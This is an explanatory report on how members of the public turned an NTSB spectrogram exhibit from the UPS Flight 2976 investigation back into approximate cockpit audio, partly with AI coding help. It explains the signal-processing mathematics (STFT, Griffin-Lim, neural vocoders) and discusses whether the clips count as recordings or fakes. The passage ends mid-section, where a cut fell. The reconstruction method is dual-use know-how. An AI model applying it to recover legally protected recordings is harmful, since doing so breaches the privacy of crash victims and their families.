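# Public records and AI reconstruction: what the UPS Flight 2976 docket case shows

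## The crash, the docket and the events of May 2026

UPS Airlines Flight 2976, a cargo flight, crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025, killing fifteen people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, publishes its evidence. Federal law forbids it to release the sound from a cockpit recorder. In May 2026 the agency put online a picture of part of the sound from Flight 2976's recorder, as one exhibit in a file of thousands of pages. Within about two days, members of the public had turned the picture back into rough audio. The NTSB closed its entire online collection of investigation files, then reopened most of it before the end of the month.

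Government bodies often publish charts, counts and summaries computed from records they must keep secret. The Flight 2976 exhibit was derived from such a record, and the agency that published it did not know that anyone could reconstruct the record from it.

### The crash

The aircraft was an MD-11F, a three-engined freighter from McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing. It crashed at about 5:14 p.m. local time, at the start of a domestic flight to Honolulu. Shortly after the nose lifted for take-off, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that joins engine to wing, tore away from the wing, and a fire broke out. The aircraft never climbed above 30 feet before it struck a UPS warehouse, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet*, a summary of the preliminary report that the NTSB issued later that month. The aircraft came down in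 an industrial area south of the runway. Investigators found signs of fatigue cracks, which grow as metal takes repeated loads, in the parts that had held the pylon to the wing.

The crash killed all three crew members and twelve people on the ground. Another twenty-three people on the ground suffered physical injuries. The NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), gave the figure of twelve in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, but the agency's *Investigative Hearing* (2026) page gives eleven. The difference is one person who survived the crash with serious injuries and died 51 days later, as the NTSB (2026) explained when it announced the hearing.

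### The agency, its dockets and the recorder

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. At the end of an investigation, the Board issues an official finding of probable cause and, where it sees a need, recommendations to prevent a repeat. It does not assign legal blame, and at the Flight 2976 hearing Homendy ruled out questions about fault, outside litigation or liability.

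The evidence goes into a docket, the public online file for an investigation. Section 801.30 of the federal transport regulations, which CustomsMobile reprints, requires the NTSB to compile a docket once an investigation is complete, with the investigators' factual reports and the documents and exhibits the agency considers pertinent. But when the NTSB holds an investigative hearing, where it takes sworn testimony to establish facts, it can open a hearing docket beforehand. The Flight 2976 material therefore became public while the investigation was still running, about a year before the latest date the agency expected for its final report.

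The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) is a crash-protected device that records speech and other sounds in the cockpit. Investigators study the speech for what the crew noticed and did, and sounds such as alarms, clicks and changes in engine note for signs of what the aircraft was doing. NTSB staff listen to the recording in soundproofed rooms at the agency's Washington headquarters, where they also prepare a transcript of the relevant parts. By law, the NTSB must publish the transcript but must not release the audio. When reporters visited the rooms in January 2026, the NTSB engineer Chris Babcock told them that the arrangement gives "a really high level of protection to the actual audio". His remark appears in Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, an NPR story of 30 May 2026 and the fullest early account of the affair.

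A spectrogram is a picture of sound that shows time along one axis, frequency (heard as pitch) along the other, and strength as brightness or colour. A steady tone appears as a level line, and an investigator can measure the line's frequency and compare it with the frequencies that an engine or a warning horn produces. The NTSB calls such an analysis of a CVR recording a sound spectrum study.

### From the hearing to the closure, 19 to 21 May

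The hearing took place in Washington on 19 and 20 May 2026. It covered fleet safety processes (how operators and manufacturers report and follow up faults) and the design requirements for pylons. The voice recorder was not a topic. The parties were Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), UPS, the maintenance company ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace and the airline division of the Teamsters union. In *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*, published on the aviation news site AVweb, Ryan (2026) reported testimony on maintenance reporting and on earlier findings about the bearings in the engine mounts.

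The docket opened to the public on the first morning. Skores's CNN report, *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, listed some of its contents: thousands of pages of reports, video of the engine separating, the CVR transcript, and a PDF with an analysis of a spectrogram of the recorded sound.

Investigators made the spectrograms to try to identify a "high pitch ringing sound" from its frequencies. The sound began on the recording just after the aircraft rotated (raised its nose to leave the ground). They put the images in the docket with the other evidence. The source of the ringing was still unknown when Michigan Public carried the NPR story on 30 May. The images appear to have covered about the last 30 seconds of the flight, based on the clip that Skores described, which also contained sound from tests that the NTSB had carried out on another aircraft.

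On 20 May Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes YouTube videos, commented on the exhibit in a social media post. He wrote that the NTSB does not release cockpit recordings but had released an image of a spectrogram, and that he was not sure this was wise because "you can probably reconstruct a lot of audio" from the data in the image. *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation* (Claburn, 2026), an article on the technology site The Register, presented the post as a warning to the agency, while some of Manley's followers took it as a challenge. The post could be read either way because it alerted the NTSB and the public at the same time.

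John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines, was among those who tried. He told NPR that he knew nothing about audio and that the job took him about ten minutes. McElhone, who often uses AI tools to write computer code, said "The AI is just using tools that already exist". He thought somebody could write the same code by hand, but much more slowly. By his account, AI made the work faster and removed the need for expertise, but the method was ordinary signal processing. McElhone did not post his result, but others posted theirs, and clips with echoes and background noise began to circulate.

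On Thursday 21 May, the NTSB (2026) announced in a post on X at 7:07 p.m. UTC that its docket system was temporarily unavailable, and it put the same text on its *Docket Status* page. The agency acknowledged that "advances in image recognition and computational methods" had let individuals reconstruct approximations of cockpit audio from its sound spectrum images. It restated that federal law prohibits the release of such audio, and said it would examine the scope of the problem and evaluate solutions. It hoped to restore access as soon as possible but gave no date.

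The public lost access to documents from thousands of investigations, most of which had nothing to do with the UPS crash. The NTSB's wording suggests a reason for such a broad closure, since it referred to imagery from "NTSB investigations" in the plural and named Flight 2976 as one instance. If one sound spectrum study could yield speech, older ones might too, and the staff did not yet know which dockets contained them. NPR's reporter called the move unprecedented and Skores called it rare. Neither cited an earlier case of the NTSB doing the same.

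### What the people involved said

Jennifer Homendy's response on X was stronger than her agency's statement. She called it "deeply troubling" that emerging technology could extract CVR audio from visual data that the NTSB shares to help the public understand an accident. She wrote that the ban on releasing such audio exists to protect privacy, preserve the integrity of investigations, and respect the victims and their families. She announced that the docket was offline and that the NTSB was urging X, Reddit and other platforms to remove what she called "disgusting, manipulated posts". Claburn found some of the clips still online when his article appeared on 23 May.

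Homendy's post used the word "manipulated", while the NTSB's formal statement used "approximations". A listener who had seen only the post might think somebody had doctored or invented the audio, but in the statement the agency concedes that the clips derive from its own images.

To explain how the images had got out, an NTSB spokesperson told CNN that the agency shows its work and had been publishing this type of material for years, and that "Nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture". That may well be true of the agency's staff, but other people already knew it was possible. Claburn mocked Homendy's phrase "emerging technology" on the same ground, citing a signal-processing paper from 1984. The spokesperson added that staff were now checking that nothing else in the docket could compromise anyone's privacy.

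About a week later, a second spokesman, Peter Knudson, gave yet another explanation in a statement to NPR. He said the NTSB had longstanding procedures to protect cockpit recordings and had acted after learning that "artificial intelligence may allow approximations of cockpit audio to be digitally reconstructed". The statement of 21 May had not mentioned artificial intelligence by name. Knudson's explanation makes the danger sound newer than McElhone's does, because McElhone said the AI had only put existing tools to work.

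Manley first replied publicly to the agency with "Thanks for looking into this." When he later spoke to NPR, he still held that the NTSB should not have published the images, but he no longer thought he had handled the discovery well. "The mistake was for me to idly speculate in public", he said, about something that could have serious legal consequences. He had not intended for the affair to become "this kind of wild thing", and said that with more thought he would have experimented further on his own or simply notified the NTSB. Security researchers similarly have a custom of reporting a flaw to the responsible organisation before telling the public.

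People who replied to the NTSB on X were divided. Some felt for the families and saw no use in hearing a person's last moments. One user, Matthew Keys, objected to the closure, saying it was inappropriate for a government agency to remove a repository of public records "regardless of the reason". Another asked why the NTSB had released the imagery at all.

### The reopening, and the position in December 2026

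The NTSB restored most of the dockets within nine days of its announcement. According to early reports, 42 investigations were still closed, including Flight 2976. Knudson told NPR for its story of 30 May that the Flight 2976 docket was back and that 41 others remained under review. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the agency reopened only the UPS docket between the two counts, although the NTSB has not said so explicitly. Both counts are a tiny fraction of the thousands of investigations that went offline.

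The system was in use again by 1 July, when investigators posted new documents on Flight 2976. Funk (2026) drew on them for the Associated Press in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*. In one submission, UPS blamed Boeing for incorrectly advising that failure of the bearings inside the pylons would not endanger the aircraft. Boeing and FAA officials had already acknowledged at the May hearing that they misunderstood the risk. In August the NTSB released a large set of documents on the 2025 crash of a medical jet in Philadelphia, which PhillyVoice summarised in *3 findings from NTSB investigation into the Northeast Philly medical jet crash* (2026).

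It is less clear what happened to the 41 dockets. None of the releases on the NTSB's *Newsroom* (2026) page from 30 July to 21 September concerns the docket review, and no later announcement about it is known as of early December 2026. Forty-one is therefore the latest known count, but it may be out of date, since the agency could have restored those files without a press release.

As far as public announcements show, the crash investigation is also unfinished, with no final report or finding of probable cause. In her closing remarks on 20 May (NTSB, 2026), Homendy said that the agency aimed to finish within 12 to 18 months of the accident and hoped to have answers by May 2027. Funk reported in July that the final report might come late in 2026 or early in 2027. Homendy had told the families that her staff would now be in "analysis mode" and might not speak publicly for a while.

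## How a picture of sound can be turned back into sound

A spectrogram leaves out phase, the point each frequency's wave has reached in its cycle. Without it, a computer cannot simply reverse the calculation that produced the picture, so the people who turned the Flight 2976 image into audio had to supply the missing phase. Two engineers published a general method for doing this in 1984, and a machine that played spectrograms aloud existed in the 1940s.

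### From sound to picture

Digital audio is a long list of numbers, or samples, that trace the pressure of a sound wave thousands of times a second. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the list into short windows, each a few hundredths of a second long. Each window begins before the previous one has ended, so neighbouring windows overlap. For every window the software works out which mixture of steady waves, at which strengths and phases, adds up to the sound in it. This calculation is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). Balan, Casazza and Edidin, in *On Signal Reconstruction Without Noisy Phase*, define it like this, apart from a change of letters:

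$$X(m,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{W-1} w(n)\,x(n+mH)\,e^{-2\pi i k n/W}$$

Here $x$ is the list of samples, $W$ is the number of samples in a window, and $H$ is the number of samples from the start of one window to the start of the next. The index $m$ identifies the window, and $k$ identifies the frequency. The weights $w(n)$ usually fade the sound in and out at the edges of the window. The exponential stands for a wave that completes $k$ cycles within the window, and the sum measures how much of that wave the sound contains.

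Each $X(m,k)$ is a complex number whose size is the strength of the frequency and whose angle is its phase. A computer can use both to recover the original samples exactly, by converting every window back to sound, adding up the overlapping pieces and correcting for the weights. A spectrogram shows only the size. A University of Illinois lecture defines it as $20\log_{10}|X(m,k)|$, which is the strength in decibels. Plotting software gives each value a shade or colour, with one column for each window and one row for each frequency.

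For speech, the strengths matter far more than the phases. Balan and colleagues describe a widespread belief among speech engineers that phase is irrelevant to recognising words, and they say most speech recognition systems began by keeping the strengths and discarding the phases. An investigator's chart of a cockpit recording shows the strengths, so it preserves the half of the transform needed to recognise the words.

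### Why overlap makes the phase recoverable

Suppose a recording contains a steady tone of 1,010 hertz (cycles per second), and the windows start 20 milliseconds apart. The tone completes 20.2 cycles in that time, so its phase must advance by a fifth of a cycle from each column to the next. Anyone who can read the frequency off the picture can therefore calculate the change in phase. A voice contains many frequencies that shift all the time, which makes the arithmetic much harder, but its phases are constrained in a similar way. Where two windows overlap, both must contain the same sound, and most combinations of guessed phases break that rule.

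Neighbouring rows also share information, because a short window spreads a pure tone across several nearby frequencies, an effect called spectral leakage. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025), a paper on simulating what people hear through cochlear implants, gives leakage and overlap as the reasons phase estimation works.

Without overlap, the constraint disappears. Suppose a signal of three samples, 1, 2, 3, is cut into the pieces (1) and (2, 3). Flipping the signs in the longer piece gives 1, −2, −3, but every strength in both pieces stays the same, so the two signals produce the same picture. According to *STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015), most signals have this problem when the windows do not overlap. When they do overlap, the strengths identify almost all signals, provided that none of the weights is zero, the window is no longer than half the signal and the transform samples enough frequencies.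 Only the overall phase remains unknown, which for real audio means that every sample in the recording might have its sign flipped, a change nobody could hear.

For signals that vary continuously instead of forming a finite list, however, Grohs and Liehr (2022) proved in *Non-uniqueness theory in sampled STFT phase retrieval* that no regular grid of strengths, no matter how fine, is enough to identify every signal uniquely. The theorem shows that some signals can be confused with each other, but not that two different spoken sentences ever can be. Practical results with speech suggest that this ambiguity is not what limits reconstruction.

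### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published the best-known method for estimating the phase. Theirs is the 1984 paper that Claburn cited against Homendy's phrase "emerging technology". The algorithm needs only the strengths, and it works by going back and forth between the picture and the sound:

1. Guess a phase for every point in the picture. Random guesses will do.
2. Combine the guessed phases with the known strengths, and convert the result to sound.
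3. Apply the STFT to that sound. This gives a new set of strengths and phases. The strengths no longer match the picture, because the guessed phases clashed where the windows overlap.
4. Keep the new phases, throw away the new strengths and put the known ones back.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the changes become very small.

The improvement comes from steps 2 and 3. Step 2 produces a real sound, so the phases that step 3 measures from it are consistent with one another, unlike the guesses. Restoring the known strengths disturbs that consistency a little, and the next round restores some of it. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes this as alternating between two sets. One contains every grid of numbers with the right strengths, and the other contains every grid that an actual sound could produce. The algorithm looks for a grid that belongs to both.

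Griffin and Lim showed that the mismatch between the picture and the spectrogram of the estimated sound shrinks with each round and that the process settles down, but they did not show that it settles on the original sound. It can stop at an answer that no small change would improve, even when a much better one exists, and different starting guesses can give different results. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) reports that the algorithm often fails to recover a signal even when it has a perfect set of strengths and is run from several starting points.

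This seems to conflict with Slaney's *Pattern Playback from 1950 to 1995* (1995), which used a version of the same algorithm and reported that reconstructions from spectrograms were indistinguishable from the original sound. The difference is probably partly because Slaney judged by ear. Many different waveforms sound alike, so a reconstruction can miss the original waveform and still sound right. Slaney's program also avoided bad starting points by sliding each new window along the sound it had already built until the two lined up best, instead of guessing at random. Slaney also had the exact strengths from the transform, which someone working from a published picture does not have.

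Researchers have kept refining the method. Peer, Welker and Gerkmann (2022), in *Beyond Griffin-Lim*, combined it with an algorithm from optics, which has the same problem of missing phase, and got better speech in fewer rounds. Nenov, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Griffin-Lim algorithm*, introduced a faster variant and proved that both it and an earlier fast version converge. People had been using the earlier version for a decade without a proof.

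### How much sound a picture can hold

Suppose a spectrogram covers 30 seconds, is 1,500 pixels wide, shows frequencies from 0 to 6,000 hertz, and was made by software using 40-millisecond windows. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe the docket's image. Audio that reaches 6,000 hertz needs 12,000 samples a second, twice the highest frequency.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Time per pixel column | 20 milliseconds |
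| New audio samples per column | 240 |
| Samples in each window | 480 |
| Spacing between frequencies | 25 hertz |
| Strengths per column | 241 |
| Strengths in the whole picture | 361,500 |
| Audio samples in 30 seconds | 360,000 |

A window of 480 samples yields 480 complex numbers. Because audio samples are real numbers, the complex numbers above the midpoint mirror those below it, which leaves 241 different strengths. Each column of the picture starts 240 samples after the previous one, so the picture holds almost exactly one strength per sample of sound. The full transform holds twice as much data because it also stores the phases.

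Balan and colleagues proved that, for almost any choice of what to measure, $2N-1$ strengths are enough to identify every real signal of $N$ samples. With $2N-2$ or fewer, some signals cannot be told apart, whatever is measured. The example would need 719,999 strengths to meet the $2N-1$ standard and has about half as many.

The theorem does not strictly apply to spectrograms, because it concerns real measurements with no special structure, while the Fourier transform is complex and highly structured. But a guarantee in *STFT Phase Retrieval* leads to a similar figure. It covers transforms that sample at least twice as many frequencies as the window has samples. For the window in the example, that means 960 frequencies, of which 481 give different strengths, or about two for every new sample.

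Recovery may still be possible with fewer than two strengths per sample. Balan and colleagues also proved that with just over $N$ strengths, a typical set of measurements still identifies most signals, although not all. The example exceeds this lower threshold by only 1,500 of its 361,500 strengths, so it has almost no surplus. Surplus measurements matter because errors in some can cancel out against the others. Without them, every error in reading the picture carries over more or less directly into the sound.

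The words can still be intelligible. Speech sounds differ mainly in their formants, the broad bands of energy that move as the speaker's mouth changes shape, and these are easy to see in a spectrogram. The picture also preserves the pitch of the voice. A voice with a pitch of 120 hertz produces lines 120 hertz apart, nearly five rows in the example, which is enough to separate them. The texture of the sound is less well preserved. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) lists extra reverberation and "phasiness", a hollow, smeared quality, among the usual faults of Griffin-Lim speech, and attributes them to poor starting phases. The echoes in the Flight 2976 clips fit that description, although a noisy cockpit and a poor image could have caused some of them.

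So far the example has assumed that somebody can read every strength exactly. A published chart loses more than the phase:

- **The colour scale.** If 256 shades cover a range of 80 decibels, each shade spans about 0.3 decibels, or roughly 4 per cent in strength. That hardly matters. The ends of the scale do more harm, because every sound below the quietest shade comes out the same colour, and so does every sound above the loudest.
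- **Image compression.** The JPEG format discards fine detail within blocks of eight by eight pixels. In the example one block covers 160 milliseconds and about 200 hertz, and the burst of a "t" or a "p" is much shorter than that. Other formats, such as PNG, preserve every pixel.
- **The size of the picture.** Shrink the image to 600 pixels and each column advances by 50 milliseconds, which is longer than the window. If the software simply dropped the surplus columns, a fifth of the sound would leave no trace at all. *Phase Retrieval* (2015), a survey of the field, gives this as a case where most signals become impossible to identify.
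- **The axis limits.** Frequencies above the top of the chart disappear, and much of the energy in an "s" lies high up. A chart that starts at zero and reaches high enough to show a ringing sound, however, takes in most of the range that speech occupies.

Such errors can leave a picture that no sound would produce. Slaney found an extreme case in hand-painted spectrograms, whose solid black patches do not correspond to any valid waveform. The algorithm could only find the nearest possible sound, which was buzzy.

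It is hard to tell how the docket's image compares with the example. At one byte each, the example's 361,500 strengths take up about a third of a megabyte. Manley's warning of 20 May, as Claburn quoted it, referred to "the megabytes of data encoded in this image". That would fit a finer picture than the example's, but file size is only a loose guide because colour takes up extra bytes without adding information about the sound.

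### Playing spectrograms before 2026

In the late 1940s Frank Cooper of Haskins Laboratories, a speech research centre in the United States, built a machine called the Pattern Playback. According to the laboratory's *Legacy* pages, a spinning wheel made light flicker at 50 frequencies, all multiples of 120 hertz, up to 6,000 hertz. The light fell on a strip of film with a spectrogram on it, and the pattern's brightness controlled how much of each frequency reached a light sensor. An amplifier turned the sensor's signal into sound. The voice was monotone because the frequencies were fixed, but Slaney quotes Cooper's group as finding the speech "highly intelligible".

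Cooper's team often painted simplified patterns by hand because they wanted to learn which features of a spectrogram make a sound recognisable as speech. By about 1949, their machine could also turn a photographic copy of a real spectrogram into intelligible speech, without restoring the original phases.

The closest precedent for the docket case needed only ordinary software. Patrick Feaster, writing on the website Phonozoic (2009), played three spectrograms printed in 1946 and 1947. The programs he named, including AudioPaint and Coagula, treat any digital image as a spectrogram, and musicians had already used them to play pictures such as the Mona Lisa. Feaster inverted the black-on-white images and got speech. The 1947 book gives one sentence as "she was waiting on my lawn", but Feaster heard "at my lawn", the wording of a standard telephone test phrase, so the playback appears to have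 corrected the printed caption. These were short sentences recorded in a laboratory, far easier material than a cockpit during an engine failure. Still, like the people who used the NTSB's exhibit in 2026, Feaster took a picture of speech that had been published for people to look at and turned it into sound.

By 2026 the better method was also textbook material. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* is a chapter in an open online textbook on speech processing, and the University of Illinois lecture covers why inverting a spectrogram is difficult and how to do it.

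### Neural vocoders

AI can also turn spectrograms into sound. A neural vocoder is a network that has learned from many hours of recordings what waveform usually goes with a given spectrogram. In text-to-speech systems, one network converts the text into a spectrogram, and a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a voice.

Most vocoders start from a mel spectrogram, which merges the rows into fewer bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing does. *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (2026) writes this as $\log(\mathcal{A}|\mathbf{S}|)$, where $|\mathbf{S}|$ is the grid of strengths and $\mathcal{A}$ merges the rows. The vocoder therefore has to restore both the missing phase and the frequency detail lost in merging. Systems often use about 80 bands, so each column may hold only a third as many numbers as a column in the worked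 example.

A vocoder can work from so little because it uses patterns learned from its training data to fill in what is missing. Griffin-Lim contains no information about speech and processes a voice, a jet engine and a piano in the same way. Every detail in its output comes from the given strengths or the starting guess. Early vocoders such as WaveNet built the waveform one sample at a time, which was slow, according to *MelShield* (2026), a paper on watermarking synthetic speech. Diffusion vocoders such as DiffWave instead start with random noise and remove it in stages, using the spectrogram as a guide.

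Recent systems are fast and tolerant of errors. The system in *Real-Time Streaming Mel Vocoding with Generative Flow Matching* (Welker, Peer and Gerkmann, 2025) ran on an ordinary laptop's graphics chip with a total delay of 48 milliseconds. It scored better than the established vocoder HiFi-GAN on both estimated sound quality and how closely the waveform matched the original. *UMelCodec* (2026), which compresses speech into very little data, uses a vocoder that avoids explicit phases. Its network predicts a related transform made only of ordinary positive and negative numbers, which a computer can turn directly into sound.

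*Ultra-Low-Bitrate Mel-Spectrogram-based Neural Speech Coding with Flow-Matching-based Refinement and Vocoding-driven Reconstruction* (2026) notes that vocoders still produce natural-sounding speech when the spectrogram is artificial or moderately distorted. Damage to the picture is usually audible with Griffin-Lim, but a vocoder can mask it with plausible speech. A clean-sounding clip is therefore weak evidence that the picture was good or that the clip is faithful to the recording.

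The two approaches can also be combined. *GLA-Grad++* uses Griffin-Lim inside a diffusion vocoder to steer its output towards the given spectrogram, so current speech synthesis still uses the 1984 algorithm.

### How far this was an AI event

John McElhone told NPR that an AI tool wrote code that applied existing methods to the image. He did not mention a network that generated a voice. Somebody else may have run a vocoder on the exhibit, but the reconstruction did not depend on one. A reader could easily mistake the reconstruction for voice cloning, in which a network imitates a particular speaker, because many headlines presented it as AI's work. Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots* is typical.

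Somebody who knew nothing about audio would once have had to learn what a spectrogram is, find out that the phase was missing, discover Griffin-Lim and get a program to work. A coding assistant can now do most of this from a description of the goal. McElhone recalls that it took him ten minutes with AI, but that is only one person's account, and he never posted his audio, so nobody else can judge how good the result was.

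In its statement of 21 May, the NTSB blamed "advances in image recognition and computational methods". Singling out image recognition is odd, because a program can read a spectrogram by matching positions to times and frequencies, and colours to strengths, without recognising anything. The software that Feaster used in 2009 already did the equivalent, though an AI tool may have saved people from measuring the axes themselves. "Computational methods" is more accurate if it covers coding assistants and faster computers, but the mathematics is about forty years old.

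The spokesperson's remark that nobody knew audio could be recreated from a picture, also carried by the Colorado news station KRDO, is wrong as a general statement. Cooper's laboratory knew it in the 1940s, and by 2026 so did anyone who had taken a course like the one at Illinois. Perhaps some NTSB staff knew that the transform was reversible but assumed that a picture in a PDF was too coarse to yield speech. That would have been an understandable mistake, because whether speech can be recovered depends on details such as the width of the image and the length of the window, and finding out takes a calculation or an experiment.

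One piece of evidence supports the agency's side. The agency says it had been publishing such material for years, yet neither NPR nor Claburn mentions an earlier reconstruction from an NTSB docket. If the method was so old and well known, somebody might have tried it sooner. Cheap AI coding help could explain why it happened in 2026, but so could Manley's post, which told a large technical audience that the exhibit existed and that speech was probably hidden in it. McElhone needed both, because the post gave him the idea and the AI wrote the code.

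## Whether the recovered audio is the recording, an approximation or a fake

Journalists and officials have called the Flight 2976 clips recordings, approximations, recreations and fabrications. A genuine voice from the cockpit is a secret that the NTSB must keep, while an invented voice gives nothing away, so the choice of word affects what a reader thinks the agency lost. Coverage of the case ran together five different things:

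- A copy duplicates the recording itself.
- A measured reconstruction is sound that software calculates from published measurements of the recording, such as the strengths in a spectrogram. Griffin-Lim produces this kind of output.
- A model-filled reconstruction starts from the same measurements, but a trained model, such as a neural vocoder, fills the gaps with plausible sound.
- A transcript reading is a synthetic voice speaking the words of the published transcript.
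- An invention has no source in the recording.

### If the cockpit had sounded different

A recording, an approximation and a fake differ in whether, and in which respects, the output would have changed if the original had sounded different. This idea comes from a debate about photographs. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued that a photograph depends on the scene in front of the camera regardless of what anyone believes about it, whereas a painting depends on what the painter believed. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, Magnus (2023) asks whether AI-generated images resemble photographs in this way.

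Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, explain a similar dependence with a thermometer. Its reading carries information about the room it is in because the reading would be higher if the room were warmer. It carries no information about a second room that happens to be the same temperature, because warming that room would not change the reading.

For cockpit audio, the test gives these answers:

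| Output | Would different words change it? | Would different timing or pitch? | Would a different texture of voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured reconstruction | Yes, where the picture is fine enough | Yes, roughly | Partly |
| Model-filled reconstruction | Only where the measurements settle the word | Mostly | Often not |
| Transcript reading | Only if the transcriber heard the difference | No | No |
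| Invention | No | No | No |

When a synthetic voice reads the transcript, its words depend on the judgement of the NTSB staff who transcribed the recording. If they misheard a word, the voice would speak the mistake clearly. Invented cockpit dialogue can match the recording only by chance, though it may well include a standard phrase that the crew really used.

Mistakes in a clip can also show what it was made from. Walton observed that someone reading a description may confuse a house with a horse, because the words are alike, while someone looking at a picture is more likely to confuse a house with a barn. Magnus uses this difference to distinguish AI images from photographs. Software reading a transcript aloud might pronounce "wind", meaning moving air, as in "wind a clock". Audio reconstructed from a spectrogram is more likely to replace a word with one that sounds similar.

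### Mixed cases

Some clips would combine several sources, for example by taking the words from the transcript and the timing from the spectrogram. Magnus considers a similar mixture, a photograph of a hat pasted onto a photograph of Abraham Lincoln. Each photograph still depends on its own subject, but the combination is not evidence that Lincoln wore the hat. In the mixed clip, the length of a pause is evidence about the cockpit, but the tone of voice is not.

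A trained model can also turn a blurred syllable into the wrong word. Suppose a pilot says "tower", but the picture is too coarse to show the short burst that distinguishes a "t" from a "p". The model produces a clear "power" because that word is more common in its training data, whereas Griffin-Lim would leave the consonant audibly blurred. The model would have produced the same sound if the pilot had said "power", so the first consonant in its output carries no information about the recording, although the vowel and the pitch still do.

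A cloned voice is harder to judge by ear. If somebody trained a model on interviews with a pilot and had it read the transcript, the output would be based on the pilot's real voice, and colleagues might recognise it. It would still contain no information about how the pilot spoke during the flight.

Even a perfect copy can mislead if people attach it to the wrong event. After Air India Flight 171 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, a Mayday call circulated as audio from its black box. The fact-checking site Factly found that the clip came from a different flight and had been online since 2009. The Air Current's *AI slop fills the information void of Air India crash investigation* describes two fake investigation reports on the same crash, almost certainly written by AI, that prompted airline pilots to ask whether the claims in them were true. The publication could produce similar documents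 with ChatGPT, including pilot profiles and a timed sequence of events.

### Which label fits the Flight 2976 clips

The clip that Skores described was most likely a reconstruction, because it included sounds from the NTSB's tests on another aircraft. Software reading the crew's words aloud would be unlikely to add those sounds, but a program converting the exhibit into audio would have reproduced them if the exhibit included their spectrograms. McElhone's account of his own attempt also points to a reconstruction. Other people may have run their results through a vocoder or a noise remover, so the clips in circulation may not all be of the same kind.

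By calling the clips "approximations", the NTSB concedes that they resemble the recording but doesn't specify how closely. The term covers both measured and model-filled reconstructions. It could describe a clip with every word right but the voices blurred, or one with clear voices but several wrong words.

Homendy's word, "manipulated", is accurate in the limited sense that people processed an image to get sound, but it also suggests doctored speech.

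"Fabricated" is accurate only for audio that was generated from the transcript or invented. The aviation magazine FLYING used the word in the headline of Godlewski's *NTSB: UPS Cockpit Voice Recordings Fabricated With AI*, which attributes the claim to the NTSB, although the agency's statement did not use the word. The photo caption describes people using AI to "animate the crash transcripts", which would mean the audio was generated from the transcript, but Godlewski's text follows the NTSB's account that the clips were approximations reconstructed from images. Smits (2026), in *AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations*, wrote that the clips were "not fabricated from scratch" but later called them "fabricated audio".

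The opposite mistake appears in *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It calls the output "cockpit voice recordings", as if a copy of the original recording had leaked.

The NTSB's decision to take the spectrograms offline is an argument against calling the audio "fabricated". The decision made sense because the audio depended on those images. If people had merely made a synthetic voice read the transcript, removing the images would have protected nothing, because the transcript is public by law. A fake could still hurt the families, but only a faithful reconstruction would reveal confidential information, mainly how the crew said the words and what else the microphones picked up.

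### Clear sound and wrong words

Experiments on speech enhancement, which cleans up noisy recordings, show that the resulting audio can sound clear but be inaccurate. Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PASE*, added noise, and in many cases echo, to 1,000 samples of people reading aloud, then ran the results through several enhancement systems. A speech recogniser transcribed the output, and the researchers calculated the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. They also used software to estimate how good the audio would sound to a listener, with higher scores meaning better sound.

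| Audio | Estimated quality | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 3.26 | 2.60% |
| Noisy version, untouched | 1.44 | 14.35% |
| Adobe Enhance Speech | 4.09 | 21.32% |
| StoRM, a diffusion model | 2.55 | 45.94% |
| PASE, the researchers' own system | 3.09 | 7.49% |

Adobe's commercial product scored higher for quality than the clean original, but the speech recogniser made more errors on its output than on the unprocessed noisy audio. PASE roughly halved the errors, so a trained model does not necessarily make speech less faithful. PASE builds on a network that had already learned which sequences of speech sounds are likely and was then trained to match the clean version of each noisy sample.

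People who never hear the original are no better than software at noticing the problem. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which listeners rated the overall quality of English clips. A purely generative system scored highest, with 3.69 out of 5. Speech recognition software got 68.0 per cent of the characters right when transcribing the system's English output, against 70.3 per cent for the untouched noisy audio. For Japanese, which was absent from the training data, the system's processing reduced accuracy from 74.5 to 36.8 per cent, and some of the noisiest clips came out resembling English or another European language. The system also had the worst score in its track for preserving the speaker's identity.

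*Are These Even Words?* (2025) reports that in extreme cases generative models produce speech-like gibberish, especially when the input is severely degraded. All these systems start from sound rather than a picture, so their error rates do not apply to the NTSB's exhibit. But a chart of a noisy cockpit is also a degraded input, and a model that turned it into clean speech could make the same kind of error.

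### When people trust or dismiss the wrong detail

In January 2026, some members of the public mistook such detail for identification. After an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, users on X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent, who wore a mask in witnesses' videos. One post that Lead Stories (2026) collected presented an unmasked face as the killer's and asked whether anybody had seen him.

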